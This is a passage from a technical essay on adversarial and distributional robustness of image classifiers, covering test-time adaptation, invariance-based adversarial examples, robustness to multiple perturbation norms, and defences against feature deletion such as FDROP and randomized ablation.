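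Wang and colleagues note that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most probable class. Tent averages over a batch with shared parameters to avoid this, but the network can still collapse completely, because a network that confidently gives every input the same label also has zero entropy. The order of the inputs probably matters too. Wang and colleagues shuffled the test pictures, so each batch contained a mixture of classes. A camera on a motorway might see only cars for an hour, and the statistics of such a batch would reflect the cars as much as any change in the weather.

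Errors can also build up over time, as *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes, because each update starts from the last. Later methods try to limit this. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA updates the model only on inputs with entropy below a threshold, and SAR looks for parameters around which the entropy changes little. EATA's threshold removes inputs with uncertain predictions but keeps those with confident wrong ones, so it can't help when a whole cluster has crossed the decision boundary.

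### From small perturbations to natural shifts

A network trained to withstand small perturbations might also gain some protection against ordinary shifts in the data. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel covers a picture that is 3 per cent darker, but not one that is 10 per cent darker, rotated or set against a new background. Any benefit for larger changes would have to come from better features, because the guarantee applies only within the limit.

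Results on corrupted ImageNet images suggest that such benefits are narrow. A network trained on adversarial noise had an average error of 50.2 per cent, about the same as a standard network with recomputed channel statistics. Tent had a lower error than the adversarially trained network on every kind of corruption except noise, which that network had been trained on.

These corruptions are still artificial. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared over two hundred ImageNet models on natural shifts as well, such as newly collected photographs of the same classes. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. The main thing that did help was training on larger and more varied data.

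Such comparisons depend on the measure of robustness. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022), which largely follows the same method, divides accuracy on the shifted data by accuracy on the original data. A network whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75, and one that falls from 60 to 48 per cent scores 0.80, even though the first is still more accurate on the shifted data. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on the original data, so this ratio can make it look more useful than it is.

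CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, copes unusually well with natural shifts. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites evidence that this is mainly due to the diversity of its training data. A model already trained on sketches, night scenes and old photographs doesn't need a smoothness or cluster assumption to extend its labels to such images.

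## Which changes should leave the answer alone, and what if that choice is wrong?

Most defences that rely on smoothness treat all changes of the same size alike. By choosing a norm and a radius, the designer also decides which changes shouldn't affect the answer. For pictures, the usual norms are a poor basis for this decision.

### Size and meaning

Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical line of 20 white pixels on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels off and 20 others on, a change of Euclidean length √40, or about 6.3. Adding a bar of six white pixels at the top makes it a 7, and that change has length √6, or about 2.4. The shift also changes more pixels, 40 against 6, and the largest change to any single pixel is 1 in both cases. A classifier that kept its answer the same under every change as large as the shift would therefore call the 7 a 1.

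*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with photographs. Replacing the goldfinch in one ImageNet picture with a pineapple changes the picture by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is practically invisible.

A distance measure is aligned with a task if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Pixel norms fail this test. Finding a measure that passes is as hard as solving the task, because with one labelled example per class, you could then classify every input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. A designer can't expect to find such a measure, but can often name some changes that shouldn't affect the answer.

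### Building in rotations and shifts

A picture that slowly rotates traces a curve through the space of all pictures. In the early 1990s, Simard and colleagues used the direction of this curve to compare pictures and to train networks. A program can estimate the direction by subtracting the picture from a slightly rotated copy, as *Clustering and Bayesian network for image of faces classification* (2012) explains.

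Tangent distance replaces the curve at a picture w with its tangent, the straight line that touches it there, and measures how far another picture x is from that line. With several transformations, the line becomes a flat surface. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) gives the formula

distance = ‖(I − WWᵀ)(x − w)‖

where the columns of W are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the surface. The formula removes the part of the difference that the transformations can explain. If x differs from w by 3 along the direction of rotation and by 0.5 at right angles to it, the Euclidean distance is 3.04 but the tangent distance is 0.5. The straight line follows the curve only for small transformations. *A Study of Image Analysis with Tangent Distance* (2014) describes a version that also uses blurred copies of both pictures to estimate the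 transformation.

Tangent propagation uses the same directions in the loss of a neural network:

loss(f(x), y) + μ Σ (rate of change of f at x along direction t)²

The sum runs over the chosen directions t, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a Lipschitz constraint, which limits the slope in every direction, this penalty still lets the network's output change sharply when a bar is added to a 1.

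An equivariant architecture builds knowledge of these changes into its layers. A layer is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way. Convolutions have this property for shifts, at least away from the edges of the image. G-ResNet, a residual network, extends it to quarter turns and mirror images by using each filter in eight orientations.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, compared such architectures with a penalty on an ordinary network. Their method draws ten random rotations and shifts of each training picture, keeps the version x′ that changes the network's output most, and minimizes

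loss(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x))

where D is the divergence that TRADES also uses. They tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Three numbers describe such a change, so a program can simply try a grid of 775 combinations on each picture. A picture counts as correct only if the network gets every version right. A grid of 7,500 combinations lowered the results only slightly, so these figures are probably much closer to the true robust accuracy than those from most gradient attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

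| Network and training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary, random rotations and shifts | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Ordinary, worst of ten | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Ordinary, worst of ten with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| G-ResNet | 93.4 | 16.9 | 96.1 | 25.1 |
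| G-ResNet, random rotations | 93.1 | 71.6 | 95.1 | 84.9 |

The architecture alone helped little, no doubt partly because it is designed for quarter turns and the test used smaller rotations. With random rotations in training, G-ResNet beat the ordinary network by 13 points on CIFAR-10, although it also had more layers. The penalty helped an ordinary network even more, raising its worst-case accuracy from 58.3 to 73.5 per cent with just one random transformation per picture instead of ten. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml chose λ by its accuracy on the test pictures, which somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, but a wide range of values beat training without the penalty. They did not try the penalty on an equivariant network.

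They also prove that, with unlimited data, this kind of robustness doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The proof assumes that the pictures fall into separate sets, each containing the transformed versions of one picture, and that label probabilities are the same throughout a set. Norm balls don't satisfy this because they overlap, and one input can lie within ε of two others with different labels. The penalty improved ordinary accuracy on SVHN, where house numbers naturally appear at various angles, but lowered it by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.

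The designer still has to choose the transformations. *The Many Faces of Generalization* (Zhu, 2025) proposes a measure called the sample cover, roughly a small subset of the training examples whose transformed versions come close to all the others. A transformation that allows a smaller cover should help more. But the designer must also judge whether the transformation preserves the label, since rotating a 6 by half a turn makes it a 9.

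### Networks that ignore too much

A network can also fail to react to a change that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call an altered input an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label has changed but the network's output hasn't.

To find such inputs, they built an invertible network, whose output contains as many numbers as its input and determines the input exactly. Some of the output numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, similar to that of a standard 18-layer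 residual network. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in a standard 152-layer network, so invertibility is not the cause.

Jacobsen and colleagues mainly blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label but not for using the rest. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that revealed its class. A residual network trained on these images learned to ignore the digit's shape. It made no errors in training, but got 73.8 per cent of the test digits wrong when the extra pixel was missing.

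Their remedy adds a second classifier, which is trained to predict the class from the numbers the first one does not use, while the network is trained to make that prediction fail. This pushes all the information about the class into the scores. In the one-pixel test, it reduced the invertible network's error from 57.1 to 34.7 per cent. When the background texture revealed the class in training but not in the test, the error fell from 73.7 to 60.0 per cent, so the remedy is only partial.

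### A guarantee that has to be wrong

Jacobsen and colleagues do not limit the size of the change. Invariance becomes a problem for certificates when such a change falls within the certified radius.

On the line from the first section, the nearest members of A and B are at 3 and 4. Suppose the true label changes at 3.5 and a classifier has a certified radius of 0.6 at 3. The classifier then answers A at 3.55, where the true label is B. This answer is wrong even if the proof is valid, and no training method can correct it while keeping the radius at 0.6. If the label changes anywhere else between 3 and 4, the change is less than 0.5 from one of the two points, so the largest safe radius for that point is even smaller. Certified accuracy still counts the answer at 3 as a success, because it compares every answer within the radius with the label at 3.

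Tramèr and colleagues showed that this happens with real digits. Their automated attack on MNIST does not use the network at all. In the version that limits the number of changed pixels, it works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Slightly rotate and shift the training digits of other classes, and find the one that comes closest to the 8, such as a 3.
3. Split the difference between the two pictures into connected groups of pixels.
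4. Apply different combinations of these groups to the 8, and look for the smallest change that makes it look like a 3.

A simpler version limits the change to each pixel instead. Tramèr and colleagues also had one team member edit 50 digits by hand within this kind of limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as a success if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

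Changing about 26 of the 784 pixels succeeded for 55 of 100 digits. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3, the automated attack succeeded for 21 per cent of digits. With a limit of 0.4, it succeeded for 37 per cent, and editing by hand succeeded for 88 per cent.

They then tested a network that other researchers had trained and certified as 87 per cent accurate at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade examples, they matched 12 per cent of the time, about the same as random guessing.

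Defended networks did worse on these examples than an undefended one. When people gave a new label to digits altered at a radius of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with them 33 per cent of the time, and one adversarially trained at that radius never did. This comparison involves only about 21 digits, but agreement also fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues raised the training radius. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports the same pattern.

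Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost black and white, and the test set contains nothing like the altered digits. A network can therefore rely on features that are robust but wrong. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps identify an 8 in MNIST. Changing every pixel by 0.4 barely affects this count, since black pixels stay below 0.5 and white ones above it. Adding rotations and shifts to adversarial training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

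### Resisting several kinds of change

A designer who distrusts any single norm might train against several. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use the data model of Tsipras and colleagues to prove that robustness to several norms at once can be impossible. In the earlier example, an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 reverses the mean of each of the 10,000 weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An attacker whose changes may total at most 2 can flip the strong feature from −1 to 1, but can shift the sum of the weak features by at most 2, which is small compared with that sum's mean of 300 and standard deviation of 100.

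A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists one attack, and a classifier that uses the weak ones resists the other. No classifier resists both, because every classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50 per cent, which is no better than giving every input the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for attackers who either add noise or move the strong feature to another position among the weak ones, as shifting an image might.

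The conflict is milder on real pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel kept 71.0 per cent accuracy under that attack. Another, trained against changes totalling at most 2,000/255 across all pixels, kept 66.2 per cent under its own attack. If the two aims didn't conflict, one network could keep 66.2 per cent when the attacker picks the worse attack for each picture. A network trained on both attacks kept 61.1 per cent in that test, while the network trained only on per-pixel limits kept 16.4 per cent.

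A network trained on several kinds of attack may still be vulnerable to combinations of them. On MNIST, a network trained on both per-pixel noise and rotations with shifts kept 83.8 per cent accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind. Its accuracy was 62.6 per cent when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, such as half the noise with half the rotation. On CIFAR-10, combining attacks bounded by two different norms lowered accuracy only from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent.

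Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against perturbations in three norms at once, and it appeared fairly robust to all of them under gradient attacks. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50 per cent. The network had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, which protects against small changes to every pixel. Large changes to a few pixels can cross the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, which hides these changes from gradient attacks. Adversarial training itself had produced this gradient masking.

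### Measuring closeness with data

If no norm matches human judgement, a designer can try to learn a better measure. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) starts with a photograph of a rose hip and four altered versions, each with a largest pixel change of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation leave the rose hip recognizable, but the fourth alteration changes the image's class.

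Their measure, projected displacement, uses the directions in which the class eventually changes. For an input x and a perturbation δ it is

the maximum over all unsafe directions u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along u, and g(x, u) is how far one can go along u before the class changes. Suppose there is only one unsafe direction, and the class changes after a distance of 2. A perturbation of length 1 in that direction scores 0.5, while one of length 10 at right angles to it scores 0.

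If the unsafe directions and distances were all known exactly, a perturbation with a score below 1 could never change the class. In practice, the method estimates the directions from training examples of other classes, so it may miss unsafe directions that the training data don't show. The score requires no pretrained network, and existing attacks such as AutoAttack can use it in place of a norm. Muthukumar and colleagues found that it separated harmless from class-changing corruptions about as well as DreamSim, a neural network fine-tuned on people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

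Adversarial perturbations can fool neural measures like DreamSim too. A tiny change can make two nearly identical pictures count as far apart. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), earlier attempts to fix this, including one with a certificate, made the measures much worse on unaltered pictures. The paper reports better results from adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. The same fine-tuning also made DINO, another pretrained image network, better at measuring similarity between ordinary pictures.

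Robustness to small perturbations may therefore make a network's measure of closeness more like ours. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) provides similar evidence for photographs. It searches for very different pictures that produce the same response in part of a network. Pictures found with a robust network were easier to interpret, on average, than those found with a standard one, and other robust networks recognized them reliably. This seems to contradict the results on MNIST, but the size of the radius probably explains much of the difference. The robust networks used to test recognition had trained with a limit of 4/255, or about 0.016, while the MNIST attack used 0.3 and 0.4.

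### Are the usual radii small enough?

A defender of norms can reply that most researchers use radii too small to change what a picture shows. This reply is most convincing for ImageNet, where the usual limits are 4/255 or less. Half the smallest distance between classes that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured on Restricted ImageNet is 0.09, or about 23/255. However, Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of size 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, so a limit several times larger than the usual one would be doubtful even below 23/255.

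The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is also well below half the measured distance, or about 27/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people, and they criticize defences that aim for 32/255. But the reply doesn't hold for every picture at 8/255, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked pictures no longer showed the original object. They also cite evidence that perturbations computed on robust networks fool people more easily, so such pictures may become more common as defences improve. SVHN has less room, since its usual limit is also 8/255 but half its measured distance is about 12/255.

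For MNIST, the reply fails at the radii that made the dataset look nearly solved. A radius of 0.4 is more than half the measured distance of 0.737. A radius of 0.3 is less than half, but people still labelled a fifth of the digits differently after changes of that size, so distances between collected pictures overestimate the safe radius. Training at a smaller radius doesn't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained at 0.2 still did worse than an undefended network on digits altered at radii of 0.3 and above, and they expect the same conflict on harder datasets once networks become robust at larger radii.

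## What happens when an attacker deletes parts of the input?

Deleting a feature means removing it from the input or setting it to zero. A spammer can leave out the words that a filter relies on. Deletion also happens without an attacker, as when a camera develops dead pixels or a clinic skips a test that every patient in the training data had taken. (Deleting training examples is a different attack, a form of poisoning.)

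### Why smoothness doesn't cover deletion

Blanking one full-intensity pixel in a greyscale picture changes a single number from 1 to 0. This change has a Euclidean length of 1, about seven times the radius of 36/255 that many certificates use. Blanking 50 such pixels gives a length of √50, or about 7.1. Even one deletion also far exceeds the usual limits on how much any single number can change. Randomized smoothing can certify larger radii, but Cohen and colleagues could certify few ImageNet pictures at a radius of 3, the length of a change that takes just nine numbers from 1 to 0.

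The appropriate norm for deletion counts the input entries that change. A classifier that withstands any change to K pixels also withstands the deletion of K pixels. The reverse is not always true, because a deletion can only set a pixel to zero.

Ordinary networks do badly in this norm. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports an attack that uses only a network's output scores and changes 10 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. It fooled an undefended network on 99 per cent of test pictures, averaging about 98 queries per success. The attack could choose new colours freely, so a deletion attacker would probably have to delete more pixels.

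Training for smoothness in a different norm can make a network easier to fool by changing a few pixels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, cite tests on MNIST in which an attack had to change a median of 9 pixels to fool an ordinary network, but only 4 to fool one adversarially trained against small changes to every pixel.

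Such figures depend on the attack used, as they do in other norms. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes the current standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two gradient attacks with a random search and counts a picture as broken if any of the three succeeds. On one ImageNet network, when attacks could change up to 50 pixels, the random search left 40.3 per cent of pictures unbroken and a gradient attack left 30.5 per cent.

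### Training against the worst deletion

These attacks have to choose both the pixels and their new values, while an attacker who deletes features only has to choose which ones. That choice is easy for a linear classifier, and Globerson and Roweis used this in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006) to train classifiers against the worst possible deletion.

The classifier gives each feature j a weight wⱼ and predicts the sign of w·x. The label y is 1 or −1, and the margin of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The margin is the sum of the features' contributions y·wⱼ·xⱼ. Deleting a feature removes its contribution, so an attacker who can delete K features lowers the margin most by deleting the K with the largest contributions.

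For example, take an input with y = 1 whose four features all equal 1. Linear classifiers with weights (3, 1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) both give it a margin of 6. After the worst single deletion, the first classifier has a margin of 3 and the second has 4.5. After the worst two deletions, the margins are 2 and 3.

A support vector machine (SVM) minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σ [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)]₊

where [a]₊ is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum is the hinge loss, to which an example adds nothing once its margin reaches 1, and C sets its weight. Globerson and Roweis replace each margin with the margin that remains after the worst K deletions:

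½‖w‖² + C Σ [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + sᵢ]₊

Here sᵢ is the sum of the K largest contributions in example i. The method, called FDROP, is a form of adversarial training in which the inner maximum is computed exactly.

An SVM would also favour the even weights in the example, because their squared length is 9, compared with 12 for the uneven weights. The two methods differ when one feature is stronger than the others. Suppose the first feature equals 2 and the other three equal 1. The shortest weight vector with a margin of 1 is (2, 1, 1, 1)/7. The first feature contributes 4/7 of that margin, so deleting it leaves 3/7. With K = 1, FDROP favours weights proportional to (1, 2, 2, 2), which make all four contributions equal. If we scale these weights to a margin of 1, deleting any one feature leaves 3/4.

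### From a game to a quadratic program

There are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to delete 50 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, so a program can't list them all as constraints. The attacker's maximization also sits inside the learner's minimization, which makes the problem awkward for standard software. Globerson and Roweis deal with both difficulties by rewriting sᵢ. They first express it as

sᵢ = the maximum of Σⱼ αⱼ·yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, with 0 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 and Σⱼ αⱼ = K

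where αⱼ = 1 means that the attacker deletes feature j. Allowing fractions makes no difference to the maximum, because a linear function on this region is largest at a corner, where every αⱼ is 0 or 1.

They then replace this problem with its dual, a minimization that has the same value:

sᵢ = the minimum of K·zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, with vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ

zᵢ acts as a threshold, and vᵢⱼ is the amount by which a contribution exceeds it. For example, if the contributions are (3, 1, 1, 1) and K = 2, then z = 1 and v = (2, 0, 0, 0) give 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, the sum of the two largest contributions.

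Both parts of the problem are now minimizations, so the learner can solve them together by choosing w, z and v to minimize

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + K·zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ]₊

under the same constraints. This is a convex quadratic program, so standard software can find its global optimum. Its drawback is its size, since it has a separate variable vᵢⱼ for every feature of every training example.

### What the tests deleted

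The first test used synthetic data with 20 features, one of which was much more informative than the others. Globerson and Roweis deleted that feature from the test inputs with increasing probability. The SVM's error rate rose, while that of FDROP with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.

The MNIST experiment used 12 pairs of digits that an SVM finds hard to separate, such as 4 and 9, with only 50 training examples of each digit. Deleting up to 150 pixels from each test image made both the SVM and FDROP less accurate, but FDROP's accuracy fell less.

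They also trained spam filters on 50 emails and deleted up to 50 features from each test email. On a public collection, FDROP did better than the SVM even with nothing deleted. On one author's mail, it did better up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, both error rates approached 40 per cent, the share of spam in the collection, so the filters were no better than one that lets everything through.

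None of these tests used the worst-case attack that FDROP is designed for. The synthetic test always deleted the same feature. The MNIST and spam tests deleted features at random, as *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) confirms. Random deletion is far milder than a worst-case attack. Suppose a digit has 150 non-zero pixels and ten of them distinguish it from another digit. If 50 of the 150 are deleted at random, the chance of losing all ten is about one in 110,000, but an attacker can choose to delete those ten.

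Globerson and Roweis also chose K using held-out pictures with the same number of deletions as the test pictures. When the task was to tell 4s from 7s with 50 random deletions, error fell until K reached about 25. A designer who doesn't know how many deletions to expect can't tune K this precisely.

In a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), Globerson and three co-authors ran a later test that is closer to ordinary use. They trained a spam filter on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested it on 7,500 emails from three others, without deleting anything. FDROP with K = 14 classified 86.6 per cent of the emails correctly, compared with 77.2 per cent for the SVM, probably because many words that mark spam in one inbox are rare in another. The vocabulary had 206,908 words, so the quadratic program would have needed over 800 million variables. They instead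 approximated the worst-case loss from below with a growing set of linear functions, a method whose memory use grows only in proportion to the data.

According to the chapter, assuming the worst case can be too pessimistic. When training data are plentiful or nothing goes missing, FDROP may be less accurate than an SVM. Choosing K by cross-validation reduces this risk, because FDROP with K = 0 is an ordinary SVM.

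### A cap on every weight

Dekel and Shamir spread the weight more directly, by limiting the size of each individual weight. An SVM penalizes the squared length of the whole weight vector and can still rely heavily on a few features. Dekel and Shamir also give each feature a score, and the attacker may delete any set of features whose total score is within a limit. The required margin shrinks in proportion to the total score of the deleted features, so the classifier has to be more confident about an intact input than a damaged one. The result is a linear program, which is exact if every score is either 0 or 1 and approximate otherwise.

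In one demonstration, Dekel and Shamir took data with 20 features, flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random, and then added two exact copies of the label as extra features. With one copy deleted from the test data, both their capped classifier and an SVM still made no errors. With both deleted, the SVM's error rate rose to 47.7 per cent, close to guessing, because almost all its weight was on the copies. The capped classifier's error rate was 22 per cent, near the best possible. But Dekel and Shamir had given the method advance information about which features mattered most, by assigning high importance scores to the two copies.

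They also tested against an attacker who deletes the most valuable features of each input first, and their classifiers did better than the SVM on both spam and MNIST. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009), a longer version of the work, adds a comparison with a successor to FDROP. The capped classifiers were clearly better on handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. On spam and breast cancer data, with 57 and 10 features, the two approaches did about equally well against deletion. A cap can only help if there are enough informative features to spread the weight across.

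The MNIST results also depend on how much each deleted pixel counts toward the attacker's limit. When all pixels counted equally, deleting a small number of them was enough to ruin every classifier tested. Dekel and colleagues therefore gave more weight to pixels that carried more information about the label. They suggest that an engineer could install more reliable sensors for the important pixels, which would justify this weighting. The equal-weight result is the relevant one for an attacker who can blank any part of a picture equally easily.

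### Deleting features at random during training

Dropout can also prepare a classifier for deletion if it switches off random inputs instead of units inside the network. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, calculated its effect on linear classifiers for infinitely many damaged copies of each example. Each feature disappears with probability q, and the method divides the surviving features by 1 − q to keep the average input unchanged. For the squared loss, the expected loss on an example is then

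(w·x − y)² + q/(1 − q) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ²

The second term is the variance of the score under deletion. Training on the damaged copies is thus equivalent to training on the original data with a penalty on large contributions, so the program does not need to generate the copies. For the all-ones input and q = 0.5, the penalty is 12 for the weights (3, 1, 1, 1) and 9 for the even weights. Random deletion therefore also favours spreading the weight.

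It does so only because of the variance. If exactly one of the four features disappears at random, the average margin is 4.5 for both sets of weights. With the even weights the margin is always 4.5, while with the uneven ones it is 5 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. A designer who expects sensor failures can reasonably worry little about the rare bad case, but an attacker can make it happen every time.

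Both methods encode a prior about which changes preserve the label. FDROP assumes that deleting any K features leaves the label unchanged, whereas dropout assumes that deleting a random share q of them usually does. Van der Maaten and colleagues argue that deleting a few words from a document rarely changes its topic. These are also smoothness assumptions, but an input's neighbours are its partly deleted versions rather than the points in a ball around it.

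Dropout on the inputs can help even when the test data are complete. On Amazon product reviews, Van der Maaten and colleagues cut the error rate by up to 22 per cent in relative terms. The best results came from deleting 80 to 90 per cent of the features, and the error rate rose sharply when they deleted more. They suggest that few words in a review express an opinion, so heavy deletion mainly stops the classifier from relying on irrelevant ones. On MNIST digits with randomly blanked pixels, the method substantially reduced the error for all three loss functions they tried. They did not test worst-case deletion, which they considered much rarer in practice.

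### A vote over fragments

Randomly hiding pixels can give a guarantee against an attacker if the classifier does it during prediction as well as during training. In Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, a network classifies many copies of an image, each showing only k randomly chosen pixels, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. The method resembles randomized smoothing, with hidden pixels in place of Gaussian noise.

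Suppose an attacker changes at most ρ of the d pixels. A fragment that contains none of the changed pixels is exactly the same as before, so the network gives it the same answer. The share of fragments that contain at least one changed pixel is at most

Δ = 1 − (ways to choose k of d − ρ pixels) / (ways to choose k of d pixels)

The attacker can't raise or lower any class's share of the votes by more than Δ. If the winning class has a share p and p − Δ is above one half, the attacker can't change the answer.

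For example, suppose a picture has 10 pixels and each fragment contains 2 of them, which gives 45 possible fragments. If the attacker changes one pixel, 36 fragments avoid it, so Δ = 9/45 = 0.2. A winner with 80 per cent of the votes keeps at least 60 per cent, so the answer is certified. If the attacker changes two pixels, only 28 fragments avoid both, so Δ is 0.38. The same winner might fall to 42 per cent, so the answer isn't certified. With three changed pixels, Δ is 0.53, and even a unanimous vote can't be certified.

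For MNIST, Levine and Feizi got the best certificates with 40 or 45 visible pixels out of 784. With 45, changing eight pixels can affect 38 per cent of the fragments, so the winning class needs about 88 per cent of the votes to be certified against those changes. A unanimous vote can certify at most 11 pixels. Showing only 10 pixels would raise this limit to 52, but so few pixels often don't identify the digit, so accuracy drops to 74.9 per cent and the median certificate drops to zero.

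The table shows the setting with the best balance for each dataset. The median certificate is the number of changed pixels that the method can certify for at least half of all test images, counting wrong answers as failures.

| Collection | Visible pixels | Ordinary network's accuracy (%) | Accuracy with ablation (%) | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 8 pixels |
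| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0 | 78.3 | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2 | 61.0 | 16 pixels |

The program estimates the vote from a sample, as in randomized smoothing. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 fragments and allowed a 5 per cent chance of a false certificate. The medians for MNIST and ImageNet did not change when they repeated the calculation with 100,000 fragments and a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate.

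The certificates cover any change to the stated number of pixels, including deletion, but that number is far too small for larger losses. A 7 by 7 smudge affects 49 pixels, over four times the limit for MNIST at this setting.

An attack using only the classifier's answers had to change a median of 31 pixels per digit across 275 MNIST digits, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence. The certified median is 8, so the true median lies between 8 and 31. A higher figure wouldn't necessarily be better. Tramèr and colleagues could change what people saw in many digits by altering about 26 pixels, so a classifier that resists 31 changes may sometimes keep a label that is no longer right.

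Much of the method's strength comes from marking which pixels are missing. Levine and Feizi represent a pixel of brightness s by the pair (s, 1 − s), so white is (1, 0), black is (0, 1), and a hidden pixel is (0, 0). Lee and colleagues had independently proposed a similar vote that replaces hidden pixels with random values, so their network can't distinguish real pixels from replacements. Their median certificate was 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, where they counted a change to one colour channel of a pixel as a full change.

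### Deletion into another cluster

The vote is 97 per cent accurate on digits even though each fragment shows only 6 per cent of the pixels. Much of the information in a digit is evidently redundant. But a random fragment usually includes part of every stroke, whereas an attacker can delete one whole stroke and leave the others intact.

In the last section's example, adding a bar of six white pixels turned a 1 into a 7. If an attacker deletes that bar, the 7 becomes a perfect 1 again. The picture then sits in the middle of the cluster of 1s, so the cluster assumption and the methods based on it support the wrong label. An entropy penalty rewards a confident answer of 1, and self-training would add the picture to the training data with that label. A detector of unfamiliar inputs, such as DUQ, would not flag it.

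Deleting part of the 7's bar may be enough. Removing four of the bar's six pixels leaves the picture closer to the 1 (a Euclidean distance of 1.4) than to the 7 (a distance of 2). A defence that moves inputs towards the nearest dense region before classifying them would erase the remaining two pixels, completing the change to a 1.

FDROP's worst-case deletions can make one real digit look like another. Globerson and Roweis show three digits without their 50 most useful pixels, in which a 5 resembles a 3, an 8 resembles a 5 and a 9 resembles a 7. Training with K = 50 requires the classifier to keep the original labels for such images. FDROP's prior that deletions preserve the label is then false, as a norm-ball prior is when the ball extends into another class, so a smaller K is safer.

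Deletion also works in only one direction. Removing white pixels can turn a 7 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 7. So a picture that looks like a 7 can't be a damaged 1, while one that looks like a 1 may be a damaged 7. A norm ball can't express this difference because it allows the reverse of every change it allows.

### Redundant evidence and destroyed evidence

A prior can help only if the remaining features still determine the label. Suppose every pixel is black or white and an attacker can delete up to K white pixels from a picture. If two pictures from different classes each have at most K white pixels that the other lacks, the attacker can reduce both to the white pixels they share. The results are identical, so every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The 7 has six white pixels that the 1 lacks, and the 1 has none of its own, so six deletions are enough. If no two pictures from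 different classes can be made identical this way, a robust classifier exists, because all the originals that could have produced a given damaged picture have the same label.

If 1s and 7s are equally common and the attacker removes the bar from every 7, all the pictures look like 1s. No classifier can then get more than half of them right, whatever its prior or training data.

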